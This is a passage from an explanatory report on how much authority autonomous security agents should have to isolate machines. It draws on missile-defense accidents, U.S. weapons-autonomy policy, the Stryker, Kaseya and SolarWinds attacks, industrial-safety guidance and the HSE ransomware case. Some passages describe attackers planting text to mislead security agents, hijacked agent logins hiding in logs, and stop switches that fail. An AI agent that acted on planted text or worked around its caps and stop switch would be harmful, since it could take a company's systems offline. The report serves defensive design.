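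At that ratio, even a tiny error rate per flight can make a large share of engagements wrong. Patriot made two wrong engagements in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, but those two were 18% of its 11 engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that 18% rate unacceptable. With only 11 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

The total also combines two types of target. On these counts, nine of the ten targets that Patriot labeled ballistic missiles were ballistic missiles, and the only one it labeled an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case proves little, but Patriot's good record with ballistic missiles was no evidence that its anti-radiation label was accurate. The 1% threshold didn't apply to that label, because an anti-radiation missile threatens the battery rather than a city. If the missile would kill ten soldiers and a wrong shot would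 kill a crew of two, the threshold is 17%.

Training made the crews' job harder. Officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had atrophied, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of supervision and that it is often unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

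### Iran Air 655

In 1988, the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending.

The crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. People who expect an attack can read ambiguous or even contrary evidence as confirmation.

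CSET uses the case to show that a navy that favors human judgment can also make a fatal mistake. Part of its evidence for what the Navy taught is a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, and that manual is a weak guide to how this crew had trained. *Machine Failing* (2024) cautions against blaming only the crew and uses the Vincennes and Patriot cases to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents. Correct data may not help much if people can't find or read it under pressure.

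The manufacturer's lead could accept a wrong label, as the Patriot crews did, or miss correct information, as the Vincennes crew did. If she has spent an hour fighting a real intruder, she will probably expect the next alert to be real too. A colleague who isn't working on the incident could phone the factory and check one or two facts before the lead isolates the production scheduler.

### What US policy allows

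The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) revises a 2012 policy and defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Three senior officials must normally approve such a system before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it.

Defensive systems can skip this senior review if they meet all of these conditions:

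- An operator can intervene and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- The targets are equipment, not people.
- The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack.
- The system defends an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

The 2023 revision added a similar exemption for defending unmanned vehicles, as Breaking Defense reported. Exempt systems still need testing, trained operators and ordinary approval.

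The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it wouldn't govern even the military's own automated network defense, but it is still a useful model for a company. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask the operator. A substantial change in algorithms, targets or operating environment can also require a new senior review. If the manufacturer adopted the review rule, permission to isolate workstations would not extend to servers without a separate decision.

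The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, which first reported the change, that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes future systems.

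In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That deadline passed in early September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check for a newer version. The definitions are also in dispute, and Tan (2026) argues for updating them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

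A memo on drone defenses, signed on September 28, concerns how quickly officials approve equipment and does not change the rules for using it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that officials should grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The department later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed. Time-limited approval would also suit the manufacturer, and the expiry dates in Zeltser's decision record serve the same purpose.

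### What a security team can copy

**Authority that depends on conditions.** Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, and crews used it in a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The manufacturer could define an ordinary mode, with its cap of five isolations, and an attack mode that raises the cap to 50 office workstations. Only the lead or her backup could turn on attack mode, which would end after four hours. The agent shouldn't choose the mode, because a false alarm about an attack would then also widen its authority.

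The F/A-18 case also shows that a mode can change what an ordinary order does. Suppose the cap has stopped a faulty rule after five isolations and is holding 1,995 more requests. If the lead resets the count to restore protection against new attacks, the software might carry out all the waiting isolations. Resetting should cancel them, and staff should test that it does before they rely on the cap.

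**Narrow target classes.** A company should keep a separate record of the software's performance for each type of alert and machine. If the software has correctly isolated 200 workstations for password theft, that is good evidence that it handles password theft well on workstations, but little evidence about how it handles unusual logins, and even less about how it handles servers.

**Training for supervision.** Hawley wants crews to train on difficult cases, because routine drills leave them as unprepared for unusual situations as the software is. After 2003, the Army added cases like the two shootdowns to its training and taught operators to question the system's labels. But it hardly lengthened the training, and similar errors still occurred in tests of new software when events departed from the script.

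The manufacturer's lead could practice on two cases, a forgotten IT test and an intruder using IT's own software server, without being told which one she is looking at. She should also investigate some alerts by hand every week, or she may lose the skills she needs when the agent is wrong.

**Stopping after the first doubtful action.** After Patriot units shot down the Tornado, they remained in automatic mode, and the safeguard commanders added failed. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Hawley considers it lucky that there were no more missiles to shoot down.

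When an isolation looks wrong, the manufacturer can require approval for that detection rule until somebody explains the mistake, while other rules keep working. With five to ten wrong isolations a year, suspending all automatic isolation each time would often leave the manufacturer unprotected at night. For servers, one doubtful isolation is reason enough to suspend all automatic isolation.

### Where the analogy breaks down

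The most important difference between missile defense and security work favors more autonomy in security. A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor only while it is in flight, but the manufacturer's lead has almost six hours to release a workstation that software wrongly isolated at 2:10 a.m. She doesn't have to watch the software continuously, a task Hawley thinks people do badly. This argument doesn't apply to deleting a file or stopping a factory.

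Security teams can also learn faster than Patriot crews could. Patriot had 11 engagements in the whole campaign, whereas the manufacturer can check hundreds of proposed isolations a year. It can test a new rule on last year's records before letting the rule isolate anything.

Harmless activity far outnumbers hostile activity, which is a reason for less autonomy. If 4,000 workstations each start 500 programs a day, the software evaluates two million events. An error rate of one in 20,500, Patriot's rate per flight, would wrongly isolate about 98 workstations a day. The manufacturer therefore needs alerts that harmless programs almost never trigger. It should also fix its own version of IFF, for instance by requiring IT to register every test in advance.

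Fake alerts are another reason to give security agents less autonomy. Faking a missile on a radar takes equipment and skill, while an intruder inside a network may need only a few commands to make a healthy machine look infected.

Air defenders also have fewer alternatives than network defenders, who can use the manufacturer's preset blocks to stop some attacks before anyone has to judge an alert. Speed is therefore a weaker argument for giving authority to a security agent than for using Patriot's automatic mode.

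A Patriot battery can fire only the missiles on its launchers, which limits the damage a wrong label can do before the crew has to reload. Security software has no such physical limit, so a company has to cap the number of actions an agent can take.

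## Security automation as a target for attackers

Anyone who logs in as the manufacturer's agent can do everything the agent is allowed to do. If the agent is allowed to isolate every machine, an intruder who steals its login can shut down the company. Other management software has the same weakness. WaterISAC's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening Following Stryker Incident*, a notice to water utilities, warns that central control over devices and users makes such systems valuable targets, and that attackers increasingly use real logins because this is harder to detect.

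An intruder can also do damage without the login, by tricking the software into acting against legitimate users.

### Attacks through trusted software

On March 11, 2026, attackers disrupted Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, through the Microsoft systems that run its business. *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) relays a BleepingComputer report based on an unnamed source. According to that source, the attackers took over an administrator's account, created a second one with full powers, and then used the wipe command in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, to erase nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. Companies normally use this command on lost or stolen devices.

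An unnamed source gave KrebsOnSecurity (2026) the same explanation. The site also quotes a news story in which an employee said colleagues with Outlook on their personal phones had those phones wiped too. The attackers claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, but they had reason to exaggerate. The Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry used the website where the attackers claimed credit, although its statement doesn't name the victim.

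The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. According to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026), sales representatives took orders by hand, and shipping delays forced some patients who needed personalized implants to reschedule. The company's medical products kept working because they ran separately from its office systems. Stryker first said it had found no malware, but on March 23 it reported that the attackers had used a malicious file to hide their activity, though the file couldn't spread.

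Stryker told regulators on April 9, 29 days after the attack, that it was fully operational again (Whooley, 2026, *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack*). The attack materially affected its first-quarter results, but the company didn't expect a material effect for the full year.

A week after the attack, CISA (2026) issued an alert advising companies to give each administrator role only the permissions and devices it needs, require phishing-resistant logins, and require a second administrative account to approve sensitive actions such as wiping devices. The alert supports the unnamed sources' account because it warns about the misuse of legitimate management software and because Microsoft and Stryker contributed to it.

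Requiring approval from a second account provides less protection if an intruder can create administrators, as the Stryker attackers reportedly did. CISA's list of actions that need approval includes changes to administrators' roles in Intune, which partly addresses this weakness. The company also needs to protect the ability to create administrators outside Intune.

In July 2021, a ransomware group attacked businesses through Kaseya VSA, a product that IT providers use to manage their customers' computers. Kaseya estimated that the attackers had compromised fewer than 60 of its direct customers but up to 1,500 businesses that those customers served. The company told customers to switch off their VSA servers and released a fix nine days after the attack. CISA and the FBI advised providers to restrict which IP addresses could connect to such tools. If the manufacturer lets an outside provider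 isolate its machines, an attacker who takes over the provider's login could isolate them too.

In the SolarWinds attack, Russia's foreign intelligence service put a backdoor into an update of Orion, the company's network monitoring software. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* reports that nearly 18,000 customers may have received the update. SolarWinds estimated that the attackers went on to exploit fewer than 100 of them. Nine US federal agencies were among the victims.

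CISA's *ED 21-01*, an emergency order issued on December 13, 2020, required agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions of Orion immediately, because no other remedy was known. It also required them to treat every computer that Orion monitored as compromised and to reset every login that Orion stored or used. In January 2021, CISA replaced these last two requirements with rules that depended on how far the attackers had got.

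Getting the attackers out took much longer. In May 2021, five months after the first order, CISA published guidance on evicting them from the worst-affected networks (CISA, 2021). Following it meant disconnecting from the internet for three to five days, according to Vumetric's *CISA* (2021). In January 2022, CISA and some agencies were still responding, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

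The responses to the Kaseya and SolarWinds attacks both began with switching off the compromised tool. The manufacturer might have to do the same with its EDR console during an attack, when it needs the console most.

### Provoking a false response

Attackers could turn automatic defenses against their owners long before security agents existed. Many companies lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop people from guessing them. This lets anyone who knows a username lock out its owner by entering wrong passwords on purpose.

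Early intrusion-prevention systems, which blocked suspicious traffic instead of only reporting it, had a similar weakness. Some blocked whatever address an attack seemed to come from, so an attacker could make them block a supplier or one of the company's own servers by forging its address. Partly for this reason, many administrators let these systems raise alerts but not block anything.

Security agents are vulnerable to the same attacks as earlier security automation, and an attacker can also plant text that misleads them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that carefully constructed inputs can cause wrong or dangerous responses. There appears to be no public case of an attacker provoking a security agent into causing a large outage, but few agents have had enough authority to make that worthwhile.

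Two measures limit the harm attackers can do by deliberately triggering automated account lockouts. The first is to let lockouts expire. If an account locks for 15 minutes after five wrong passwords, an attacker gets at most 480 guesses a day, too few to find a decent password. The attacker can still renew the lockout every 15 minutes, so the second, better measure is to count wrong passwords from unfamiliar sources separately. The account's owner can then sign in from her usual laptop while the attacker stays locked out.

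The company can also restrict which evidence triggers an action. An intruder who controls the accounts workstation can fake almost anything about that machine, but isolating it would be correct anyway. The danger is fake evidence about other machines, which the company can guard against by letting the software isolate only the machine that raised the alert. The same rule guards against planted messages. An intruder with passwords for many workstations could still get them all isolated by setting off a real alert on each one.

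If the scheduler is on a list of systems that software must never block, attackers can't provoke the software into blocking it, but the software also can't block it after an intruder gets in. That is acceptable if a person can respond quickly, which is another reason for the manufacturer to have a backup for the on-call lead.

An action cap also limits how many responses an attacker can provoke, but the attacker can use it up. If five fake alerts exhaust a cap of five isolations, the software leaves the sixth machine, where the real intruder is, connected until someone responds. Reaching the cap should therefore page both the lead and her backup. Preset blocks shouldn't count toward the cap.

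### Controls and what each one stops

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate login for each workflow | An intruder who steals the mail-cleaning agent's login can't isolate machines | Misuse of the login the intruder has stolen |
| Permissions enforced outside the agent | Planted text can't make the agent isolate a server that its login can't reach | An administrator who can change the permissions |
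| A second person's approval for mass actions | One stolen account can't disconnect thousands of machines | An intruder who controls both accounts, or a second person who approves without looking |
| An action cap | Errors, theft and provocation can't affect more than a few machines | A few well-chosen targets |
| Logs the agent cannot alter | An intruder can't erase the record of what the login did | The action itself |
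| A stop switch | Misuse can't continue once somebody notices it | Damage done before then |
| Manual recovery without the platform | Losing the platform doesn't prevent repairs | The initial outage, and any data without a backup |

A low hourly cap on device wipes might have limited the damage at Stryker, since few companies need to erase more than a handful of devices in an hour. Requiring a second person's approval might have done the same, if the attackers couldn't supply the approver. Neither would have done much against the SolarWinds attackers, who were there to spy. Limiting what Orion could reach and which logins it stored would have been more useful.

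Investigators need logs after an attack. GAO found that agencies' investigations of the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange attacks were harder because some agencies had preserved less data than others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs. They also warn that a hijacked agent's actions look legitimate in the records because they appear under the agent's own identity. The manufacturer's log should therefore record which alert led to each isolation, so that reviewers can spot any isolation that no alert triggered.

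A stop switch must cancel the agent's login and end its open sessions as well as stop the agent, because an intruder who has stolen the login can act without the agent. The agencies also describe how a stop can fail when software checks an agent's permissions only once, at startup, and keeps relying on the result. The EDR console should therefore recheck permissions before every isolation. Login credentials that expire when a job ends also help, since stolen ones soon stop working.

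The stop switch is a target for intruders because it turns off part of the company's defense. Any use of it should page the lead and her backup, and alerts and preset blocks should keep running.

Permission to release isolated machines is easy to overlook. An agent that can reconnect a machine can correct its own mistakes, but an intruder with the agent's login could reconnect every machine the lead has isolated. The manufacturer should let the agent isolate machines and have the help desk release them, using a different login. When the agent isolates a machine by mistake, this keeps the machine offline a few minutes longer.

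Finally, the company needs a way to work without the platform. The offline passwords and repair scripts that help after a faulty update also help here, but only if neither relies on the stolen login. The people doing the repairs also need a few computers that the agent has no permission to isolate, or they could lose their own machines first.

### The worst hour with the agent's login

If an intruder steals the agent's login at 2 a.m. and tries to do as much damage as possible within an hour, the cap of five office workstations limits the damage to about $1,000. Isolating the payroll staff's workstations on payday might raise that to several thousand dollars. Each isolation also pages the lead, so the intruder would reveal the theft while doing little damage.

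If the agent is allowed to isolate all 4,300 machines, the whole company would be offline in under ten minutes at the pace reported for Stryker, nearly 27,000 devices an hour. A limit in the EDR product might slow this down. Microsoft's interface for releasing machines accepts 1,500 requests an hour, and a similar limit on isolations would leave most machines connected for the first hour, though the intruder could start with the 300 servers.

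Isolating the 4,000 workstations would cost $800,000 at $200 each, and isolating the scheduler would cost another $250,000. The total of $1.05 million excludes the other 299 servers and holds only if staff release everything fairly quickly. A release script would need almost three hours, and it would achieve nothing until somebody cancelled the stolen login. If one machine in ten had lost contact with the console, the help desk would need almost seven working days to release those by hand.

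Even so, this attack is milder than the one on Stryker, because an isolated machine keeps its data. The agent has no reason to erase devices, so its login should never have that permission.

### Pricing a grant by its misuse

The usual way to estimate the cost of an agent's authority is to add up the cost of its errors. Suppose the agent wrongly isolates five to ten workstations a year, at a cost of $1,000 to $2,000, whether it is allowed to isolate five machines or 4,300. By that measure, both levels of authority cost the same.

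Misuse adds a second cost, equal to the chance that an attacker gains control of the grant in a given year multiplied by the worst damage the attacker could then do. If that chance is 1%, an invented figure, misuse costs $10 a year under the five-machine grant. Under the 4,300-machine grant it costs at least $10,500, five to ten times the cost of ordinary errors.

The wider grant helps only when an attack spreads past the fifth machine, or reaches a server, before a person can respond. If that happens once in 20 years and the wider grant then saves $100,000, it is worth $5,000 a year, less than half the expected cost of its misuse. Its benefit would exceed that cost only if the chance of a takeover were below about 0.5% a year, and a small SOC has no good way to show that.

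A temporary attack mode with a cap of 50 workstations would probably provide much of the benefit. If the agent's login can't turn the mode on, a stolen login could then cause about $10,000 of damage, or an expected $100 a year at the same 1% chance.

The chance of misuse also depends on what triggers the action. An attacker may need only a list of usernames to misuse a grant that wrong passwords can trigger, but needs a stolen login if only a well-protected alert can trigger it. The manufacturer should therefore record beside every grant the harm from the agent's mistakes and the harm from an attacker's use of it, and refuse any grant whose benefit is less than the two combined.

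## Industrial control and safety-critical systems

Wrongly isolating a system in the manufacturer's office costs time and money, but doing so in its factory could start a fire or injure someone. Computers that monitor or control physical processes are called operational technology (OT), and office computing is called information technology (IT).

Suppose the factory bakes paint onto metal parts in a gas oven, which depends on three kinds of OT:

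- A controller is a small computer that regulates a machine. This one reads the oven's temperature sensor and adjusts the gas burner.
- An operator screen, or human-machine interface, shows the temperature, sounds alarms and lets a worker change the settings. Here it is an ordinary Windows PC.
- A safety system brings a machine to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. The oven's safety system cuts off the gas if the oven gets too hot.

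According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), safety systems often run separately from controllers so that a controller fault doesn't disable them. Some newer safety systems exchange data with the controllers.

### How plants differ from offices

For operational technology (OT), NIST ranks safety first, then availability, integrity and confidentiality, whereas office security programs usually rank confidentiality first. Many industrial processes run continuously, so engineers schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and even a reboot may be unacceptable. OT components often last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment. Many are too old or too small to run security software, and a company that installs it without the vendor's agreement can lose its support contract.

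Old equipment can also react badly to normally harmless network traffic. NIST describes a ping sweep, a quick check of which machines are on a network, that made a nine-foot robotic arm swing through 180 degrees. Another sweep froze a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. In a third case, consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into its control network, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

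An agent could stop a plant just by querying its machines during an investigation, before trying to contain a threat. Even reading, the safest of Zeltser's five classes of action, therefore needs limits in a plant.

Alerts are also less reliable in OT environments. Normal activity can look like an intrusion, and operators often share a login, which makes unusual behavior on an account harder to spot. Mistaken isolation is therefore more likely until the company has tuned its alerts to the plant, and it does more harm there.

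### One isolated operator screen

Suppose somebody has listed the oven's operator PC as an office workstation, and IT's forgotten password test reaches it one night. The playbook's five conditions all hold, so software isolates the PC and disables the account logged in to it. The sequence below is invented:

- 2:10 a.m.: The PC loses its connection to the controller, and the display freezes at a normal temperature. The controller keeps the oven running.
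- 2:15: A gas valve sticks open and the oven starts to overheat. The controller sends an alarm, which never reaches the PC.
- 2:25: The operator smells burning paint and tries to log in at a spare screen. All the operators share the account that the playbook disabled.
- 2:30: The safety system cuts off the gas.
- 2:50: The on-call lead answers her page and releases the PC in one minute.

Nobody is hurt, but the parts are ruined. With a working screen, the operator could have shut off the gas at 2:15. The lead undid the isolation easily, but she needed 40 minutes to respond, and the oven did its damage in 20. In OT, the speed of the physical process determines whether an action is reversible in practice.

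Similar accidents have happened without any automated containment. At NASA, a security patch rebooted a component that controlled a large engineering oven, which led to a fire that destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours. In Bellingham, Washington, in 1999, a poorly performing control system kept pipeline staff from seeing and reacting to a problem. The pipeline leaked 237,000 gallons of gasoline, which ignited and killed three people.

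The effect of a disconnection also depends on the equipment. NIST describes machines that alert the operator and do nothing else, machines that shut down safely, and machines that keep their last setting. Keeping the last setting may be fine for a conveyor but dangerous for an oven. The manufacturer should find out how each machine responds before allowing any person or software to disconnect it.

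### Advice and binding rules

The NIST guide is advisory for private manufacturers, who are meant to adapt it to their own risks. Its firmest statement is that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." It warns that containment may involve disconnections or shutdowns that affect operations, and suggests including operations leaders, safety staff and on-call OT staff in the response plan. It also says that login requirements should not hamper emergency actions at the machine, which is a good reason never to let software disable the operators' shared account.

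The most specific advice on AI is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. It says AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. It also tells operators to limit AI's active control of OT when no human is in the loop, and to make sure processes can fall back on ordinary automation or manual control. It describes itself as voluntary.

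These principles mainly concern AI that helps run a plant, not AI that defends it. Still, isolating an operator screen takes control away from a person, so it is reasonable to treat isolation as a safety decision. The document doesn't rule out autonomous defense, and lists "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems" as an example of what runs on business networks, where it expects most language models to run. It favors designs that push data out of the plant and give the AI no lasting connection back in. A security agent could therefore study copies of the plant's data from the office network without a login that works inside the plant.

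IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. One part sets requirements for a plant owner's security program, and another, IEC (2013), sets them for the control system. The constraints in IEC (2013) include support for essential functions. According to WinCC OA's vendor documentation, *IEC 62443 FR*, the series also includes two requirements for devices at a network's boundary, "island mode" and "fail close". A boundary device that fails closed stops traffic when it breaks. Compliance with the standards is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

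Power companies in the United States face binding cybersecurity rules. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, fined one company $10 million in 2019 for violations between 2015 and 2018, according to NIST. The fine shows that NERC enforces its rules but not how it would treat an automated response, so a power company should check the current standards before it lets software act on grid equipment.

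The main new guidance in 2026 is CI Fortify, which CISA launched on May 5 to help critical infrastructure keep running during a cyber conflict. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the guidance isn't binding but could matter later in regulatory examinations, insurance disputes or lawsuits. A company that ignores it might therefore have to explain why after an incident.

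The American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026) recommends the initiative to hospitals as guidance. Hospitals should treat a bedside monitor much like an operator screen, since isolating it could keep a nurse from seeing that a patient is in trouble. They also need to check the rules that apply to each medical device.

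### What software can still do

Software can still do a lot to protect a plant without touching the machines people use to control it. The table lists suggested approvers for each measure at the manufacturer, drawn from the groups NIST wants in the response plan.

| Measure | What software may do alone | Who approves the rule beforehand | Who must agree at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive monitoring | Read a copy of the plant's network traffic and raise alerts | Control engineers, after testing the sensor | Nobody |
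| Blocking between office and plant | Refuse every connection that is not on an approved list | Control engineers and the SOC | Nobody, unless the block would cut an approved connection |
| Closing remote access | End sessions that nobody registered | Plant manager | Shift supervisor, if the session is registered |
| Island mode | Close remote access and propose the remaining steps | Plant manager and executives | Plant manager or a named deputy |
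| Isolating an operator screen or controller | Nothing | Nobody, because the agent's login must not allow it | Shift supervisor, once operators have another way to see and control the machine |
| Changing or disconnecting a safety system | Nothing | Nobody, for the same reason | The engineers responsible for it, at the machine |

Passive monitoring reads network traffic without sending anything to the machines, but some methods of copying that traffic can slow a plant's network. NIST therefore advises testing sensors before installing them and then letting them learn normal traffic patterns.

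Blocking at the boundary suits automation because the plant can usually keep working for a while without its connection to the office. If the software wrongly blocks the production scheduler, the factory can work from its printed schedule. A block inside the plant, however, could cut an operator off from a controller.

Outside engineers often repair plant equipment over remote connections. NIST suggests using timers to remove access when nobody needs it, telling plant staff about planned sessions, and labeling the connection devices so staff can unplug them quickly. The shift supervisor should agree before software ends a registered session, because the engineer may be halfway through a change to a controller.

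NIST says companies can run automatically updated antivirus software on general-purpose plant machines such as engineering workstations and backup servers, with updates from a server inside the plant network. Scans and updates can slow time-critical processes, so they should run when the machine isn't needed. Staff program the controllers from engineering workstations, so an alert on a workstation should go to a control engineer immediately.

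### Island mode

Island mode disconnects a plant from every other network while the plant keeps running and its internal connections stay intact. Isolating a machine through EDR, by contrast, also cuts the operator screen off from the controller.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide to this kind of isolation, came out on July 28. The FBI and other partners joined in publishing it, according to CISA (2026). Its example, an invented electricity transmission company, disconnects in five steps:

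1. Stop remote workers from reaching the plant network.
2. Stop remote access from the company's own premises.
3. Cut all connections between the plant and other company networks.
4. Cut the less important connections to other plants.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The manufacturer should define in advance what triggers each step. It could let software take the first step when the SOC declares an intrusion in the office network, since that step at worst delays a repair. The third step needs a person's approval because the scheduler sends orders to the factory over those connections.

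The main reason to rehearse isolation is to find hidden dependencies. Plant computers may rely on the office network for logins, clock synchronization, storage or backups, and some could stop working hours after they are disconnected. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan and testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since testing only a few may miss a dependency. A planned weekend shutdown would be a good time for the manufacturer's first rehearsal.

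Keeping a plant disconnected has its own risks. Systems miss security updates, outside teams see less of the plant, and staff carry data in on USB drives that may be infected. If the EDR product needs an internet connection, the SOC may also lose its view of the plant's computers and its ability to release isolated ones. Staff should therefore release any wrongly isolated machines before disconnecting the plant.

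CISA wants critical infrastructure operators to plan for weeks or months of isolation, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. A factory that makes metal parts doesn't need to meet that target, but planning for a few days would cover many office intrusions. Organizations that depend on internet services or widely scattered sites may not be able to isolate fully. For them, the guide recommends stronger boundaries and the ability to rebuild vital systems quickly.

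### The cost of acting slowly

These limits could leave an intruder in control of the oven while staff try to reach the plant manager. In December 2015, attackers remotely operated breakers at more than 50 Ukrainian regional substations and cut power to over 225,000 customers. They also erased files on at least one operator screen. If an intruder controls an operator's screen, the operator has already lost control, and leaving the screen connected doesn't protect anyone.

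Attackers may also be inside the network before anyone sees an alert. SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches 'CI Fortify' to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict* reports CISA's warning that adversaries have already embedded themselves in critical systems and are positioned to cripple OT. The FBI's alert about ARTEX listed manufacturers among the targets. But the published breakout times don't measure how long an intruder needs to get from an office network to a controller, so they don't show how quickly a plant must respond.

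NIST's rule against security measures that impair safety doesn't resolve this either, because leaving an intruder connected can also impair safety. When an attack comes through the office network or a remote session, cutting that connection is usually better than isolating the operator's screen. It stops the intruder's commands and leaves the operator in control. In 2013, an intruder reached the control system of a dam in New York but couldn't have operated its gate remotely, because the gate control was disconnected for maintenance.

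Cutting the route does little against malicious software that is already running inside the plant. Staff there must then choose between manual control and a shutdown, and the company should have trained them for both. Unstaffed sites are harder to handle because help may be hours away. NIST suggests they may need built-in remote shutdown or disconnection. Software could trigger either without approval if engineers have shown that the site stops safely, and if stopping it doesn't endanger people who depend on its output.

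Plant operators already let some automated systems act without human approval. When attackers tampered with the safety system at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, its processors detected mismatched code and shut the process down safely. This authority is reasonable because engineers design each safety system around particular hazards and a known safe state. Safety systems can still act in error, as they did at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia in 2008. A software update on one computer reset some data, and the safety systems interpreted the missing data as a drop in cooling water and forced a 48-hour shutdown.

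People can also shut down far more systems than an attacker has reached. In May 2021, ransomware encrypted IT systems at Colonial Pipeline, which carried more than 100 million gallons of fuel a day to the US East Coast. The company shut down over 5,500 miles of pipeline to contain any damage. NIST reported in 2023 that there was no evidence that the ransomware directly affected the pipeline's operational technology.

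Colonial couldn't have been sure at the time how far the attackers had got, so the shutdown may not have been a mistake, and software facing the same uncertainty might not have decided better. But if Colonial could have disconnected the pipeline from its office systems and kept running it safely, it would have had an alternative to stopping everything. The aluminum producer Norsk Hydro switched to manual operations when ransomware hit it in 2019. The manufacturer can practice both disconnection and manual operation before it needs them, by running the oven for a shift with the office network disconnected and then for an hour with the operator screen off and an engineer standing by.

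## Who owns the decision: security teams and IT operations

In the factory, the shift supervisor must agree before anyone disconnects an operator screen. The manufacturer also needs to decide who has that authority in the office. Its on-call lead can isolate workstations, but the servers belong to IT operations, the department that keeps the company's systems running. If she sees an intruder on the file server, she may only be able to ask IT operations to disconnect it.

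Companies tend to judge security teams by the intrusions they stop and IT operations by uptime, the share of time that systems are available. This helps explain why the two disagree. Under the earlier formula for acting without waiting, the company should isolate the production scheduler at once only if the alert has more than a 71% chance of being real. A server team blamed for downtime but not for intrusions has no reason to isolate it at any probability below 100%, while a security team blamed only for intrusions has a reason to isolate it at any probability above zero.

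Few people in security or IT operations consider only their own team's interests, but neither team has much reason to work out the cost to the whole company. IT operations has good grounds for caution, because security software has caused some very large outages and a security analyst may not know what a server does. But an intruder keeps moving while the teams decide, which is why Hutchins argued in MalwareTech that faster alerts achieve little when other departments control the response.

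### What happened at Ireland's Health Service Executive

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services and has more than 70,000 computers and other devices. At about 1 a.m. on May 14, 2021, criminals set off ransomware on its network. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, covers the warnings staff received beforehand and how they responded.

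The attackers got in on March 18, when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. On March 31, antivirus software on that workstation detected Cobalt Strike, a tool for controlling compromised machines, and Mimikatz, which steals passwords. The HSE had set the software only to monitor, so it blocked neither.

The manufacturer lets software act on this kind of alert at night. Isolating the workstation would have cut off the attackers' foothold 44 days before the ransomware. They might still have returned through other workstations infected by the same phishing campaign.

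The attackers reached the HSE's servers on May 7. Over the next week, several people raised the alarm:

| Date | Who warned whom | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 10 | A hospital asked its security supplier about Cobalt Strike alerts | The supplier called the risk low because antivirus software had dealt with the threat. In fact, the software had failed to quarantine the files. The hospital didn't investigate. |
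| May 12 | The HSE's security supplier emailed its security operations team about alerts on two servers | The team ran the scans that the supplier requested |
| May 12, late evening | A second hospital told the HSE's IT office that its network was compromised, and asked about two addresses | The addresses belonged to HSE servers, but the HSE wrongly concluded the next day that the hospital was attacking it |
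| May 13 | The HSE's supplier emailed again about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | The security operations team asked the server team to restart servers |
| May 13 | The Department of Health's supplier warned the department of a possible attack | The department called in the national cybersecurity center and a response firm, which installed EDR on most of its systems |

Restarting a server doesn't keep it off the network or cancel a stolen password. The HSE also had a specialist response firm on contract and didn't call it.

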